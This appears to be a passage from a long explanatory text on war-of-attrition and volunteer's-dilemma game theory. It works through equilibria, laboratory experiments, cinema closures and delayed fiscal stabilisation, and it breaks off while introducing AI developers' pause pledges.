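In the symmetric mixed equilibrium, each of N players volunteers at the same rate λ.

1. A player who waits has N − 1 others who might volunteer, at a combined rate of (N − 1)λ.
2. Waiting costs 1 a week and brings a prize of 10 at that rate. The player is indifferent if (N − 1)λ × 10 = 1, so λ = 0.10/(N − 1).
3. All N players together volunteer at a rate of Nλ = 0.10 × N/(N − 1).
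4. The average wait is 1 divided by this rate, or 10(N − 1)/N weeks.

A group of two therefore waits 5 weeks on average, and a group of ten waits 9. A larger group has more people who could end the standoff, but each of them also has more people who might give way instead. The second effect is larger because a player is indifferent between waiting and giving way only if the others' combined rate of giving way is 0.10 a week, whatever the size of the group. The player's own rate adds another 0.10 in a group of two, but just 0.011 in a group of ten.

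Ten people who wait nine weeks lose 90 between them, which equals the total burden that the nine who don't volunteer avoid. As in the two-player game, nobody expects to do better by waiting than by volunteering at once.

*Let George Do It* recounts the economist Mancur Olson's 1965 argument that larger groups fall further short of providing what their members need. In the one-shot volunteer's dilemma, everyone chooses simultaneously, and the job may never get done. If the job is worth twice the burden of doing it, the chance that nobody volunteers rises from 25% with two players to 46% with ten. In a war of attrition, somebody eventually volunteers, and the average wait never exceeds ten weeks.

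### Unequal burdens and bystanders

Suppose the job is a burden of 20 for A, 10 for B and 8 for C. In Wang's formula for unequal players, each player's rate of volunteering is the sum of all the players' ratios of delay cost to prize, divided by N − 1, minus the player's own ratio. A volunteers at a rate of 0.0875 a week, B at 0.0375 and C at 0.0125. A therefore does the job 64% of the time, although it is hardest for A. The paradox of the two-player game carries over to larger groups, and it can be wasteful. In Wang's example of three firms in a market with room for two, the most efficient firm leaves 52% of the time and the least efficient only 14%.

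Two players with known payoffs always have a mixed equilibrium, but three may not have one in which all of them randomise. If C's burden is 5 instead of 8, the formula gives C a negative rate, which is impossible. Two players can still randomise while the third never volunteers. For example, A could volunteer at a rate of 0.20 a week and C at 0.05, while B waits. Their combined rate of 0.25 is more than the 0.10 B needs to make waiting worthwhile. C could not take B's place, because A and B would volunteer at a combined rate of only 0.15. C needs 0.20, so C would rather do the job immediately.

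As with two players, there are also immediate-concession equilibria, and any one of the three may be the volunteer.

### When burdens are private

Bliss and Nalebuff (1984), in *Dragon-slaying and ballroom dancing*, assumed that each person knows only their own burden from doing the job. In the equilibrium they found, people with larger burdens wait longer, so the person with the smallest burden does the job. Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, calls this efficient in the sense that the right person does the job. The group still loses time finding out who that is.

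When everyone in a group of N people has the same delay cost of 1 a week, Levin's notes give the average wait as the expected value of the smallest burden multiplied by (N − 1)/N. If burdens are equally likely to be anything from 0 to 40, the average wait is 6.7 weeks for two or three people, 6 weeks for four and 3.3 weeks for ten. Each person holds out longer as the group grows. Someone with a burden of 10 will wait up to 1.5 weeks with one colleague and up to 13.6 weeks with nine. The average wait is still shorter in a group of ten because the group probably includes somebody who hardly minds the job and volunteers early.

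This reverses the earlier result about group size, but only when burdens vary a lot. If they all lie between 9 and 11, a larger group can't include anyone with a much lower burden, and the average wait grows from 4.8 weeks for two people to 8.3 for ten. An analyst considering whether to invite more people should therefore ask how much their burdens differ.

People can also gain by not learning their own burden. Morath considers two colleagues who know that a manager will pick one of them at random if neither has volunteered by a certain date. Suppose that date is five weeks away, each colleague loses 1 per week of delay, and each one's burden is equally likely to be 4 or 20. A colleague who doesn't know their burden waits, because they expect to lose 12 by volunteering but only 11 by waiting (5 from the delay and 6 from the draw). One who learns that it is 4 volunteers, losing 4 instead of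 an expected 7, while one who learns that it is 20 waits. If only one colleague finds out, and the other knows this, the informed colleague loses 9.5 on average and the uninformed one 5.5. Asking in a meeting how much work a task would involve can therefore be a mistake. Morath finds that this advantage disappears when the time limit is long, and both colleagues then prefer to know.

### When volunteering stops being worthwhile

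Bliss and Nalebuff's equilibrium is not the only one, and Bilodeau and Slivinski (1994) object in *Toilet Cleaning and Department Chairing* that it doesn't settle who volunteers. They go back to known payoffs but give each member a limited time to enjoy the benefits. The game then almost always has only one subgame perfect outcome, in which a particular person volunteers immediately.

Take a university department that needs a chair. The table ignores discounting and measures time from today.

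| Member | Gain per year from having a chair | One-off burden of the job | Years needed to recover it | Years until retirement | Last date worth volunteering |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ines | 10 | 10 | 1 | 5 | year 4 |
| Jonas | 5 | 10 | 2 | 10 | year 8 |
| Karim | 4 | 12 | 3 | 20 | year 17 |

After year 8, neither Ines nor Jonas would take the job. Karim would gain nothing by waiting longer, so he would volunteer in year 8. Shortly before then, Jonas would foresee this and leave the job to him. Karim, knowing that Jonas would wait, would volunteer at that earlier point instead. The same reasoning applies at every earlier date, so Karim volunteers today, even though he has the largest burden and the smallest yearly gain.

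The volunteer is the person whose last worthwhile date is latest. With a discount rate r, a yearly gain g and a one-off burden f, the time needed to recover the burden is

(1/r) × ln(B/(B − 1)), where B = g/(r × f).

A large gain relative to the burden and a long stay in the group both make a person's last date later. Bilodeau and Slivinski say that impatience does too, but this is true only if B stays the same, which requires the impatient person to gain more each year. If yearly gains and burdens are equal, impatience makes the date earlier. At a discount rate of 10% a year, Jonas would need 2.2 years instead of 2 to recover his burden, so his last date would be earlier.

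It is easy to apply this argument backwards. In the shrinking market described earlier, the firm that gave way was the one for which winning would stop being worthwhile sooner. Here, the person who gives way is the one for whom conceding stays worthwhile longer, because someone who will soon have no reason to volunteer can safely wait for the others.

Members may also care who does the job, since a chair can favour teaching over research. Bilodeau and Slivinski show that this makes no difference as long as every member would rather have any colleague do the job than do it themselves. If Jonas would rather be chair himself than have Karim do it, he may run for the post to keep Karim out, and the department is no longer in a war of attrition.

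As in the shrinking market, the prediction depends on the players knowing the dates and following a long chain of reasoning. It therefore suits a few colleagues with fixed retirement dates better than a large group of strangers, whose situation would be closer to Bliss and Nalebuff's case.

### Members who may be unable to help

A group member who doesn't volunteer may be shirking, or may be too busy looking after a sick relative. *An N-person war of attrition with the possibility of a noncompromising type* (Kambe, 2019) studies groups in which each member may be unable to volunteer and cannot prove it. A member who can't volunteer acts exactly like a stubborn type, and this possibility again leaves only one equilibrium.

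Suppose A, B and C have burdens of 20, 10 and 5, and each is unable to do the job with probability 5%. Kambe's method then gives the following sequence:

- **At the start:** C volunteers with probability 89%.
- **Until week 7.5:** B volunteers at a rate of 0.20 a week and C at 0.10. A only waits.
- **From week 7.5:** C would have volunteered by now if able to. A becomes active at a rate of 0.10, and B slows to 0.05.
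- **After week 37:** Nobody volunteers, because all three must be unable.

In a two-player standoff, either player may give way at any point from beginning to end. With three players, one can sit out the early weeks because the other two are likely enough to volunteer soon that waiting is worthwhile. A meeting in which two people look uncomfortable and a third seems unconcerned is therefore consistent with equilibrium, and the third may still volunteer later.

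A affects the contest between B and C even while doing nothing. C volunteers at the start with probability 89%, compared with 78% if A weren't there. With A there, someone else might do the job if C can't, so B doesn't need to have used up every chance of volunteering by the time C has. This shortens the contest between B and C from 15 weeks to 7.5. C then has less time to volunteer gradually, so it must volunteer at the start more often.

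Kambe proves that adding a more reluctant member makes an immediate volunteer more likely when members' strengths are similar enough and the most eager member is no more likely than the others to be unable to volunteer. But Kambe also describes a group in which adding a fourth member makes an immediate volunteer less likely. When the two most eager members are identical, neither volunteers at the start, however many others join them.

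As in the two-player game, at most one player has a positive probability of volunteering at the start. Under Kambe's assumptions, this is the weakest player, meaning one who is impatient, finds the job easy or has much to gain from it. That is a more believable prediction than the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs, in which A usually did the job.

### When several players must give way

A market may have room for only one of three firms, so two have to leave. In *The Generalized War of Attrition* (1999), Klemperer and Bulow study such contests, in which N + K players compete for N prizes and each player privately knows how much a prize is worth to them. The contest ends when K players have conceded. How it unfolds depends on whether players who concede early can stop paying the costs of the contest.

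If players stop losing money once they leave, as firms do when they exit a market, all but one of the K surplus players leave immediately, and the remaining N + 1 compete for the N prizes. Suppose three firms are competing for a market that only one can win, and one of them plans to leave in a week. Waiting that week costs it 1, and it wins only if both rivals leave in the meantime. If each has a 10% chance of leaving, independently of the other, the chance that both do is 1%. A day before the firm's planned exit, waiting costs only a seventh as much, but the chance that both rivals leave in time is about one forty-ninth as large. As the planned date approaches, the chance of winning shrinks much faster than the cost, so the firm should leave sooner, whatever date it chose. Once only one more exit is needed, the cost and the chance of winning shrink in proportion, and waiting can be worthwhile.

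The players with the smallest prizes leave at once, even though nobody can see anyone else's prize. Levin explains this as a limiting case. If leaving saves a player almost all of the delay cost, the weakest players drop out in very quick succession. Wang finds equilibria with the same immediate exits when payoffs are public, but the players who leave early need not be the weakest.

In the other case, players continue to suffer losses until the whole contest is over, even after they concede. Levin's example is a faculty meeting that nobody may leave until five people have agreed to join a committee. Similarly, when firms argue over a technical standard, a firm that gives up its own design still loses sales until the industry settles on one. Here the date when a player concedes doesn't depend on how many must concede or on who already has. A player who is about to give up has lost anyway and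 only wants the contest to end soon. If conceding a little earlier made the others finish sooner, the player would do so, so in equilibrium the others' dates can't respond to an earlier concession.

The table gives averages for three players competing for one prize, with values between 0 and 40 and a delay cost of 1 a week.

| After conceding, a player pays | Wait for the first concession | Further wait for the second | Total spent by all three |
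|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 weeks | 10 weeks | 20 |
| Half the delay cost | 1.7 weeks | 10 weeks | 30 |
| The full delay cost | 3.3 weeks | 10 weeks | 40 |

A legislature that needs several members to change sides is usually closer to the last row. During a shutdown, a senator who gives way before enough colleagues do still faces voters whose government is closed. Early concessions therefore come more slowly than in a price war, and an observer can infer little from a lone defector about when the rest will follow.

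### When a rival's concession leaves a player with nothing

So far, a player has always been glad to see someone else give way. In a committee that needs consensus, members are glad to see someone on their own side give way only if they want the standoff to end more than they want to win it. *Voting as a War of Attrition* (Kwiek, Marreiros and Vlassopoulos, 2019) studies committees that must agree on one of two options. Members who care more can hold out for longer, so the length of the delay shows how strongly people feel. The committee may then choose the better option more often than it would by a simple majority vote, which counts mild and strong preferences equally.

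Majority rule can make two players who are holding out against the same opponent compete with each other. In *Multilateral War of Attrition with Majority Rule*, Eraslan, Evdokimov and Niu (2023) consider a chair who needs the agreement of only one of two other players to divide a sum. The chair can concede to either of them, and either can concede to the chair. The first concession ends the standoff for all three, and the player left out gets nothing.

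Suppose the sum is 100, the chair demands 70, and the other two players demand 70 and 69. The chair would never concede to the player who wants 70, because the other player demands less. The player who wants 70 therefore gains nothing by waiting and accepts the chair's terms at once. The player who wants 69 must then also accept at once or be left out. Each has an even chance of getting the remaining 30, for an average of 15, and the chair gets 70 without delay. Only the other two players can give way immediately here, whereas in the two-player game either side could.

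The prize condition fails between the two competitors because the worst outcome for each is that the other concedes. Each competitor is therefore in a war of attrition with the chair but in a race with the other competitor.

If both competitors demand exactly 70, the chair can't turn to one who demands less, and a long standoff becomes possible. In an equilibrium where nobody concedes at the start, each of the three expects 30, and delay wastes the other 10. The competitors together then expect 60 instead of 30, so they have good reason to agree on a common demand before the bargaining begins. Agreeing doesn't guarantee them 60, though, because there is still an equilibrium in which both give in immediately.

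## Checking the predictions against behaviour

The versions of the theory make different predictions about who gives way and when, and an outsider can check some of these differences against behaviour. The table lists each version's predictions for two players.

| Version | Who concedes | How long it takes | Effect of raising one player's delay cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Immediate concession, known payoffs | Whoever both players expect to | No time | None, unless expectations change |
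| Mixed equilibrium, known payoffs | More often the stronger player | Random, with a constant chance of ending each week | The *other* player concedes faster |
| Private payoffs, symmetric equilibrium | The weaker player | Longer if the weaker player is fairly strong | That player concedes sooner |
| Small chance of stubbornness | Usually the weaker player | Often no time, otherwise random up to a last date | That player is more likely to concede at the start |
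| Known last dates | The player the dates single out | No time | None, unless the order of the dates changes |

The last column is the sharpest test. Suppose B's delay cost doubles to 2 a week. In the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs, B's concession rate stays at 0.05 a week and A's doubles to 0.20. Now suppose payoffs are private, with strengths between 0 and 40, and A doesn't know about the increase. A's behaviour can't change, and B gives up after two or three days instead of a week and a half.

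Another test is whether players respond to a visible difference that affects nobody's payoff, such as who arrived first. It should have no effect in the mixed equilibrium, but it can decide which immediate-concession equilibrium the players settle on.

The lengths of past standoffs are less informative. An analyst with records of several hundred strikes might find that the longer a strike has lasted, the less likely it is to end in the following week. Private payoffs would produce this pattern, but so would a mixture of strikes that all follow the mixed equilibrium with known payoffs. If half of them end at a rate of 0.20 a week and half at 0.05, the overall rate is 0.125 at the start and 0.077 among the strikes still going after ten weeks, even though each strike's rate is constant. To separate the two explanations, the analyst needs to know each side's costs, which experimenters set themselves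 in a laboratory.

### Who leaves an overcrowded market

Oprea and colleagues ran their market-exit game with 190 people. In each of 20 rounds, the software paired players at random and told each player only their own cost. Either player could leave at any moment. Each round had a 1% chance of ending every second, which gave players the same reason to hurry as a discount rate of 1% a second. The published total of 3,800 contests seems to count each contest twice, once for each player, because 95 pairs playing 20 rounds make only 1,900 contests.

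The analysis covers only rounds in the second half of each session that lasted long enough for the predicted exit to happen. The player with the higher cost left first in 76% of these contests and the player with the lower cost in 18%. In the other 6%, the round ended before anyone left. The theory therefore correctly predicted who would leave first in about four out of five of the contests in which someone left. It was right almost every time when the two costs were far apart.

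Any rule of thumb that makes people leave sooner when they are losing more would also produce this pattern, as Oprea and colleagues acknowledge. The exit times are a stricter test, and the median difference between actual and predicted times was zero. People also left sooner when costs ranged from 40 to 460 than when they ranged from 95 to 405, as the theory predicts.

In half of the sessions, the cost was described as money that players lost while they stayed in the market, and in the other half as money they could have earned by leaving. The wording made no significant difference, although experiments on individual decisions have often found that people react more strongly to losses than to missed gains. This result supports counting a postponed settlement as part of the delay cost, alongside out-of-pocket expenses.

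The results provide little evidence about the most persistent players. Only one player leaves in each contest, usually the one with the higher cost, so the exit times cover roughly the upper two-thirds of the cost range. The game also has only one equilibrium, so the experiment can't show how people choose among several.

### Fighting less than predicted

Hörisch and Kirchkamp (2008), in *Less fighting than expected*, report a similar experiment with 282 people in Mannheim. Two players competed for a prize of 100 points, and each knew their own cost per second but not the other's. In the most common version, this cost was equally likely to be anything from 2.2 to 4.4 points. Because nobody could make money while the contest lasted, the game has asymmetric equilibria as well as a symmetric one. The predictions come from the symmetric equilibrium, in which a player with a cost of 4 gives up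 after 5 seconds, one with a cost of 3.3 after 18 seconds, and one with a cost of 2.5 after 65 seconds.

When the contest ran in real time, players held out for about 18% less time than predicted. When they instead named their longest wait in advance and the computer worked out the result, the shortfall was 8%, which could be due to chance. The total amount of fighting was significantly below the prediction in both versions, by 21% in real time and 11% when players chose in advance.

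Hörisch and Kirchkamp conclude that people behave differently when they watch the cost mount up in real time. They may be right, but the difference between the two shortfalls in waiting time is only slightly larger than its standard error, so the evidence that real time makes people fight even less is much weaker than the evidence that they fight too little.

Collusion doesn't seem to explain the shortfall, because players who met the same partner six times in a row behaved like those who met a new partner every round. Inexperience doesn't seem to explain it either, since there was no trend over the 24 rounds. Risk aversion might, since it shortens every player's wait by the same proportion in Hörisch and Kirchkamp's analysis. People may also be reluctant to spend more than the prize is worth, although about three players in ten should be prepared to do so in equilibrium.

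The players also had very little reason to get the timing right. If a player with a cost of 3.3 waited 18% less than the predicted time while their opponents followed the equilibrium, they would earn about 0.1 points less per round, which was worth less than a tenth of a cent.

People fight too little in some kinds of contest, but not in all. Hörisch and Kirchkamp also tested a version in which the winner pays for the whole time it had planned to stay, and players there fought slightly more than predicted, though not significantly so. Four of the five earlier experiments they list with this payment rule found too much fighting. Before using laboratory results to adjust a prediction, an analyst should therefore check whether the winner pays for time it planned to stay but didn't need. A company that has to build up its inventory before a price war may overspend, while one that can stop paying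 as soon as its rival leaves may give up too early.

### The volunteer whom the theory picks

In the university department example, reasoning back from retirement dates predicted that Karim would become chair at once. *Volunteering a Public Service* (Bilodeau, Childs and Mestelman, 2001) tested this kind of prediction with groups of three people who knew one another's payoffs. Each group needed one volunteer, and only one outcome was subgame perfect.

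Oprea and colleagues report that the predicted person volunteered only 41% of the time, while picking one of the three at random would have been right 33% of the time. The groups also took substantially longer than the predicted wait of zero.

Bilodeau and colleagues conclude that the players didn't see the subgame-perfect plan as the obvious way to play. They suggest that players couldn't accurately predict what the others would do, so they chose whatever seemed best on average. This explanation generally fits the data well.

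It also shows that a little doubt can upset the prediction. Karim's burden is 12, and he loses 4 for each year without a chair. If he thinks there is more than a one in three chance that Ines or Jonas will volunteer within a year, he does better to wait that year. His colleagues have no reason to volunteer if they follow the theory, but Karim has to be confident that they follow it.

### Why the three results differ

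One experiment found about as much fighting as predicted, one found less and one found more. The last two results don't contradict each other. The volunteers' predicted delay was zero, so they could only match the prediction or fight too much, whereas Hörisch and Kirchkamp's players, who fought too little, could have missed the prediction in either direction.

Players also needed different skills in the two experiments. In the market game, they could get close to the equilibrium by knowing roughly how long rivals usually last and leaving sooner when their own cost was high. Twenty rounds gave them a chance to learn this. The volunteers had to reason backwards from a distant date and trust two other people to do the same. More practice may not help much with that, since Bilodeau and colleagues' groups already played at least 24 rounds.

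The results of the two experiments with private costs differ less than they first appear to. The figure of zero is a median and comes mostly from players with high costs, who in theory should leave fairly soon. The 18% shortfall is an average over players of all kinds, including those who should persist for a minute or more. Oprea and colleagues also grouped exit times by cost and found that leaving at a group's median time would, in most cases, lose a player less than 5% of the equilibrium payoff. If players lose so little by missing the predicted time by several seconds, we shouldn't expect two laboratories to find exactly the same waiting times.

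### One crowd or two

Evolutionary theory predicts that the mixed equilibrium will hold when players can't be told apart, and that it will give way to an unequal outcome when they fall into two distinct roles. Oprea, Henwood and Friedman (2011), in *Separating the Hawks from the Doves*, tested this with 94 people playing Hawk-Dove, which is the biologists' name for Chicken. Each player could switch between insisting and yielding at any time during a two-minute round, and payoffs accumulated continuously at these rates:

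| | Other insists | Other yields |
|---|---|---|
| **Insists** | 0 | 15 |
| **Yields** | 3 | 9 |

In the mixed equilibrium, two-thirds of players insist and everyone averages 5. In each of the unequal equilibria, one side insists and gets 15 while the other yields and gets 3.

In half of the rounds, each player's payoff depended on the choices of everyone else in the session. In the other half, the experimenters divided the session into two groups, and each player's payoff depended only on the choices of the other group. The players knew that both arrangements existed but not which one applied, and their screens looked the same in both.

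With a single crowd, the share of players insisting reached two-thirds within seconds and stayed there. Players earned 55% of the most they could have earned together, compared with a predicted 56%. With two groups, one insisted more over time while the other increasingly gave way. By the end of a round, the shares insisting differed by about 60 percentage points, out of 100 for complete separation. The gap in the single crowd was 23 points, close to the 21 expected by chance. With two groups, earnings rose to 77% of the maximum and were still climbing, even though members of the yielding group were heading for 3 each instead of 5.

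The two groups had the same payoffs, so only history and chance could decide which would yield. The computer assigned everyone's first action at random. The group that had won the previous round won again about 90% of the time when those actions clearly favoured it, and about half the time when they clearly favoured the other group. The last round's result is therefore a good guide to the next, unless the previous loser gets a lucky start.

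Even after a pattern had formed, both groups insisted more for the first 10 or 15 seconds of a round before the usual losers backed down. The researchers compare this to a vendetta that fades. The eventual loser in an established relationship may likewise resist briefly each time a dispute reopens.

The mixed equilibrium described the single crowd as a whole better than its individual members. Most players seem to have specialised, some mostly insisting and others mostly yielding, much like the animals with fixed waiting times in Maynard Smith's argument. To predict what a particular player will do, an analyst should therefore look at that player's past choices rather than assume a two-thirds chance of insisting.

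These results don't carry over directly to a standoff that ends with the first concession. Players could reverse every choice and had the equivalent of a very long series of encounters. In an earlier experiment with only 10 to 16 repetitions, two groups came within one player of the unequal equilibrium 14% of the time. The main design also doesn't test whether the stronger player loses more often, because everyone had the same payoffs. Two individuals who keep meeting may prefer to alternate, as most of Kloosterman and Mago's pairs with equal costs did.

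Large language models mostly yield in Chicken. In *Large language models converge on competitive rationality but diverge on cooperation*, Affonso (2026) tested 25 models, 20 of which chose the risky option in fewer than 9% of rounds. But closely related models can behave in opposite ways. In *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions*, Mammadli, Woisetschläger and colleagues (2026) found that the middle-sized version of IBM's Granite 4.1 refused to swerve in 96% of single-round games, while the smaller and larger versions always swerved and earned more on average. Neither experiment let a standoff continue with growing losses, so the results are better evidence of a model's first move than of how long it would hold out.

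### Cinemas that stayed open

The number of indoor cinemas in the United States fell by 35% in the decade after the late 1940s, as households bought televisions. Takahashi used closures from 1949 to 1955 to estimate how much rivalry slowed this decline.

1. Cinemas with no local rival show how quickly falling demand alone would lead to closure.
2. The number of cinemas that each town supported before the decline shows how much they reduced one another's profits.
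3. Together, these imply when competing cinemas would have closed if they had known each other's costs.
4. Takahashi attributes any further delay to private information.

On average, cinemas closed 2.7 years later than they would have if somebody had chosen the closing dates to maximise their combined profit. In the median town, the delay reduced combined profit by 4.9%.

Private information accounts for only 3.7% of the 2.7-year delay, or about five weeks. The rest arises because a cinema that is still profitable has no reason to close for the benefit of its rivals. Such a cinema isn't in a war of attrition, because it makes money even while its rivals stay. If all costs had been public, each cinema in the model would have left as soon as it stopped covering its costs. The five weeks due to the war of attrition reduced combined profit by only about 0.2%.

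The fights were so short partly because the market was shrinking. Staying became more expensive every year, while outlasting a rival became less valuable. When Takahashi simulated the same towns with constant demand, the delay due to private information rose from five weeks to just over a year. The delay was also longer in towns with two cinemas, where it averaged eight weeks because outlasting one rival was enough to win the whole market.

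These figures measure the size of the effect if the theory is correct, but they don't independently test the theory. Takahashi couldn't observe each cinema's fixed costs, so the method assumes that cinemas followed the equilibrium and finds the costs that best explain when they closed. The estimates therefore can't confirm that cinemas with higher costs closed first, because the model assumes they did.

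### Does the loser compare itself with the winner?

In the standard war of attrition, an animal knows its own condition but learns nothing about its opponent except that the opponent is still there. Biologists call this *self-assessment*, and it implies that the loser's stamina alone determines how long a contest lasts. Under *mutual assessment*, each animal also compares itself with its opponent, and a weak animal gives up sooner against one that is clearly stronger.

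Uneven contests can be shorter on average even when neither animal compares itself with the other, so finding that they are shorter doesn't show that animals make this comparison. In the game with private prizes between 0 and 40, an animal with a prize of 10 leaves after 1.5 weeks whether its opponent's prize is 12 or 35. But if the two prizes differ by 30, the loser's prize is at most 10, so the contest can't last longer than 1.5 weeks. If they differ by 2, the loser's prize may be as high as 38, and the contest can last more than 80 weeks. A better test is whether losers of similar strength leave sooner when the winner is stronger.

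Real contests fit self-assessment only approximately. Austad's data on fights between bowl and doily spiders, for example, fit the war of attrition with some deviations. *Single Equalizer Strategy with no Information Transfer for Conflict Escalation* (2017) suggests that these deviations may arise because the spiders assess their opponents or because the cost of fighting does not rise steadily with time. The paper's own model supports the second explanation.

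The same question arises with people. A union that watches its employer's order book is comparing the employer's strength with its own, and it may give up sooner than an analyst who knows only how much is left in its strike fund would expect.

### How much to discount each prediction

With private payoffs, the forecast that the weaker side will concede deserves the most trust, particularly if the two sides' strengths are far apart. If A's and B's prizes are private, B is certain to concede in the symmetric equilibrium. The market experiment suggests putting the probability at about 80% to start, and raising it only if the gap is large and the estimates of both sides' payoffs are good. Experimenters know those payoffs exactly, but an analyst of a real standoff usually has to guess them, and a wrong guess can reverse the forecast.

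Predicted waiting times need a wider margin. Under the formula, B concedes after a week and a half, but B would lose little by leaving several days earlier, so "within about two weeks" is a better forecast than a specific date. The Mannheim results are a reason to shorten the estimate by up to a fifth if B stops paying as soon as the contest ends, but not if B has already paid for a long fight.

A prediction that depends on a long chain of backward reasoning should change the analyst's estimate only slightly. If three colleagues seemed equally likely to volunteer before the theory was applied, the experiment with volunteers would justify raising the predicted colleague's probability from 33% to about 40%. The analyst should also expect some delay, even when the theory predicts none. The prediction deserves more weight if the players have discussed the relevant dates openly, because each has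 better reason to expect the others to act on them.

The mixed equilibrium helps estimate how many members of a large, anonymous crowd will insist, but it predicts poorly when two players can see that they are different. None of these experiments supports its strangest implication, that the stronger of two players will usually give way, so an analyst would do better to ignore that implication.

When two groups face each other repeatedly, the previous winner is likely to win again. Each dispute will probably still start with a brief fight, and some members probably won't follow their group. If the groups have met only a few times, the pattern may not have formed yet.

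Predictions based on stubborn types need to allow separately for people who never try to bluff, like nearly half of the defenders in Tingley and Walter's experiment. A player with every reason to look stubborn may give way at the first challenge. How a player behaved in earlier disputes is better evidence of whether it will bluff than a calculation of what it would gain by bluffing.

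## Changing the rules so that someone concedes sooner

A mediator, a legislature or the players themselves can try to shorten a standoff by making delay more painful or concession less painful. Both changes can end it sooner, but they differ in how they affect the amount the players waste.

### Costlier delay or a smaller prize

Suppose two players each value the prize at 10 and lose 1 for each week they wait. The table shows how changes to the rules affect the symmetric mixed equilibrium.

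| Change | Prize | Average length | Total waste | Each player expects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 5 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| Both delay costs double | 10 | 2.5 weeks | 10 | 0 |
| An outsider pays the conceder 3 | 7 | 3.5 weeks | 7 | 3 |
| The winner pays the conceder 3 | 4 | 2 weeks | 4 | 3 |
| Both delay costs double and the winner pays 3 | 4 | 1 week | 4 | 3 |

Making delay more damaging again shortens the contest without reducing the waste, whereas compensating the player who concedes reduces both. Compensation works best when the winner pays it, because each unit paid then lowers the payoff from winning as well as raising the payoff from conceding. If the winner had to pay 5, the prize would be zero and neither player would gain by holding out. Promising the conceder the next turn shrinks the prize in the same way, provided there is a next turn.

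The result for delay costs also holds when each player knows only their own prize. With prizes between 0 and 40, doubling the delay cost reduces the average wait from 6.7 weeks to 3.3, but the players still spend an average of 13.3 between them.

A small chance of stubbornness makes compensation look even better. In the example where A and B are each stubborn with probability 5%, B concedes at once 78% of the time. Doubling both delay costs doesn't change this figure, because it depends only on the ratio of the two concession rates. If instead A must pay B 4 when B concedes, A's prize falls from 20 to 16 and B's from 10 to 6, and B concedes at once 85% of the time. But an ordinary A's expected payoff falls from 15.5 to 13.5, so A has no reason to offer the payment at the start, and an outsider may have to insist on it.

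### Waiting for someone else to pay the taxes

Governments sometimes run large deficits for years even though every party agrees that they must end. In *Why Are Stabilizations Delayed?*, Alesina and Drazen (1991) explain the delay as a war of attrition over who will bear the burden of ending the deficits.

France in the 1920s is one of their main examples. In 1922 a centrist finance minister proposed raising income tax by 20% across the board. Conservatives preferred indirect taxes, which would fall mostly on the poor, and Socialists wanted a tax on capital. Both opposed the plan, and eighteen months of inaction followed, while inflation rose and capital left the country. Prime minister Raymond Poincaré stabilised the budget in 1926 with a programme much like the one he had tried in 1924. It raised indirect taxes and cut tax rates for the richest.

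In the model, two groups must agree on new taxes with a present value of D. The group that concedes pays a share s, more than half, and the other pays the rest. Until they agree, the government funds a fraction γ of its spending, including interest, through inflation and borrows the rest at an interest rate r. Inflation hurts both groups, but each knows only its own loss, θ, per unit of revenue raised through it.

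1. The conceding group pays sD and the other pays (1 − s)D, so the prize is (2s − 1)D.
2. In a year of delay, inflation raises γrD. Each group pays half of this and suffers a further loss of θ times the whole amount.
3. This revenue also slows the growth of the debt, which saves the group that eventually concedes s × γrD. Its delay cost is therefore γrD(θ + ½ − s).
4. A group concedes when its rival's concession rate has fallen to its own delay cost divided by the prize:

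γr(θ + ½ − s)/(2s − 1).

D cancels out, so a larger debt doesn't by itself lead to an earlier agreement. The table shows the formula's results for an interest rate of 5% and values of θ spread evenly between 1 and 3.

| Share paid by the conceding group | Spending paid for by inflation | Average delay |
|---|---|---|
| 75% | 50% | 5.1 years |
| 60% | 50% | 1.9 years |
| 75% | 75% | 3.4 years |
| 75%, with indexation that halves θ | 50% | 12 years |

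A more equal division speeds agreement because each side gains less by outlasting the other. With an equal division, they agree immediately. Relying more on inflation also speeds agreement, because it makes delay more painful. Alesina and Drazen say this fits the idea that hyperinflation is easier to stop than inflation that is merely high. Indexation, which raises wages and other payments in line with prices, protects people from inflation and so gives them less reason to settle.

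If θ + ½ is less than s, a group would rather live with the deficit for ever than concede. Alesina and Drazen suggest that something like this happened in France in the 1930s, when deficits returned without high inflation and the stalemate lasted until the Second World War.

Alesina and Drazen also find that greater income inequality can prolong the delay if poorer groups suffer more from inflation and neither group knows the other's income. Each group then thinks its opponent is more likely to be very poor and about to give way. All these results come from the symmetric equilibrium. They acknowledge other equilibria in which one group concedes at once, so a change in the rules could also affect which group everyone expects to give way.

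### Later evidence on deficits

Alesina, Ardagna and Trebbi (2006), in *Who Adjusts and When?*, examined deficits and inflation in a large sample of countries between 1960 and 2003. They counted a country as in a fiscal crisis if its deficit was in the top quarter of the sample, which meant at least 4.75% of national income.

In the year after a crisis, countries with a directly elected president cut their deficits by an average of 3.4% of national income, compared with 1.5% in countries without one. Cuts were also larger when the government faced fewer institutional constraints or had more of its term left. Single-party control of the government and legislature brought larger cuts in the first year of a crisis, but this effect disappeared by the third year.

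These patterns fit the theory, since an opposition that can't easily block a government's plan has to work harder to keep resisting it. But countries chosen for their unusually high deficits will probably have lower ones later anyway, so the average fall in deficits after a crisis is weak evidence that crises cause concessions. The difference between political systems is more informative, but it could also arise without a war of attrition, because a government that needs nobody's consent can act faster whether or not its opponents are trying to outlast it.

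The duration of instability offers another possible test. The formula above implies that a settlement becomes less likely as time passes, because θ is lower among the groups that remain. Alesina and colleagues expect it to become more likely, and suggest that indexation may explain why Hamann and Prati didn't find this in a 2002 study of high inflation. Under the formula, no such increase is expected, so Hamann and Prati's result is not evidence against the model.

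*Political fractionalization and delay in fiscal stabilizations*, which covers 1975 to 2011, found that governments divided among more parties took longer to reduce high deficits, while divided oppositions made a reduction easier. But a divided government might be slow simply because it has more people to consult. In the abstract of a later study, *Why wait?*, diGiuseppe, Brown and Shea say there is still little empirical evidence that groups delay strategically.

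Alesina and colleagues found no consistent link between International Monetary Fund programmes and deficit cuts, though countries usually seek these programmes because they are already in trouble. In theory, a loan with binding conditions raises the cost of delay, whereas one without them lets both groups hold out longer. A deadline may help. *The Political Economy of Delaying Fiscal Consolidation*, an OECD working paper, finds that the incentive to act is weaker without one.

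### Two AI developers and a shared risk

In January 2026, the heads of Google DeepMind and Anthropic said they would favour a pause in AI development if every competitor paused too. *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) examines why such a pause might be hard to arrange even when each firm wants it.

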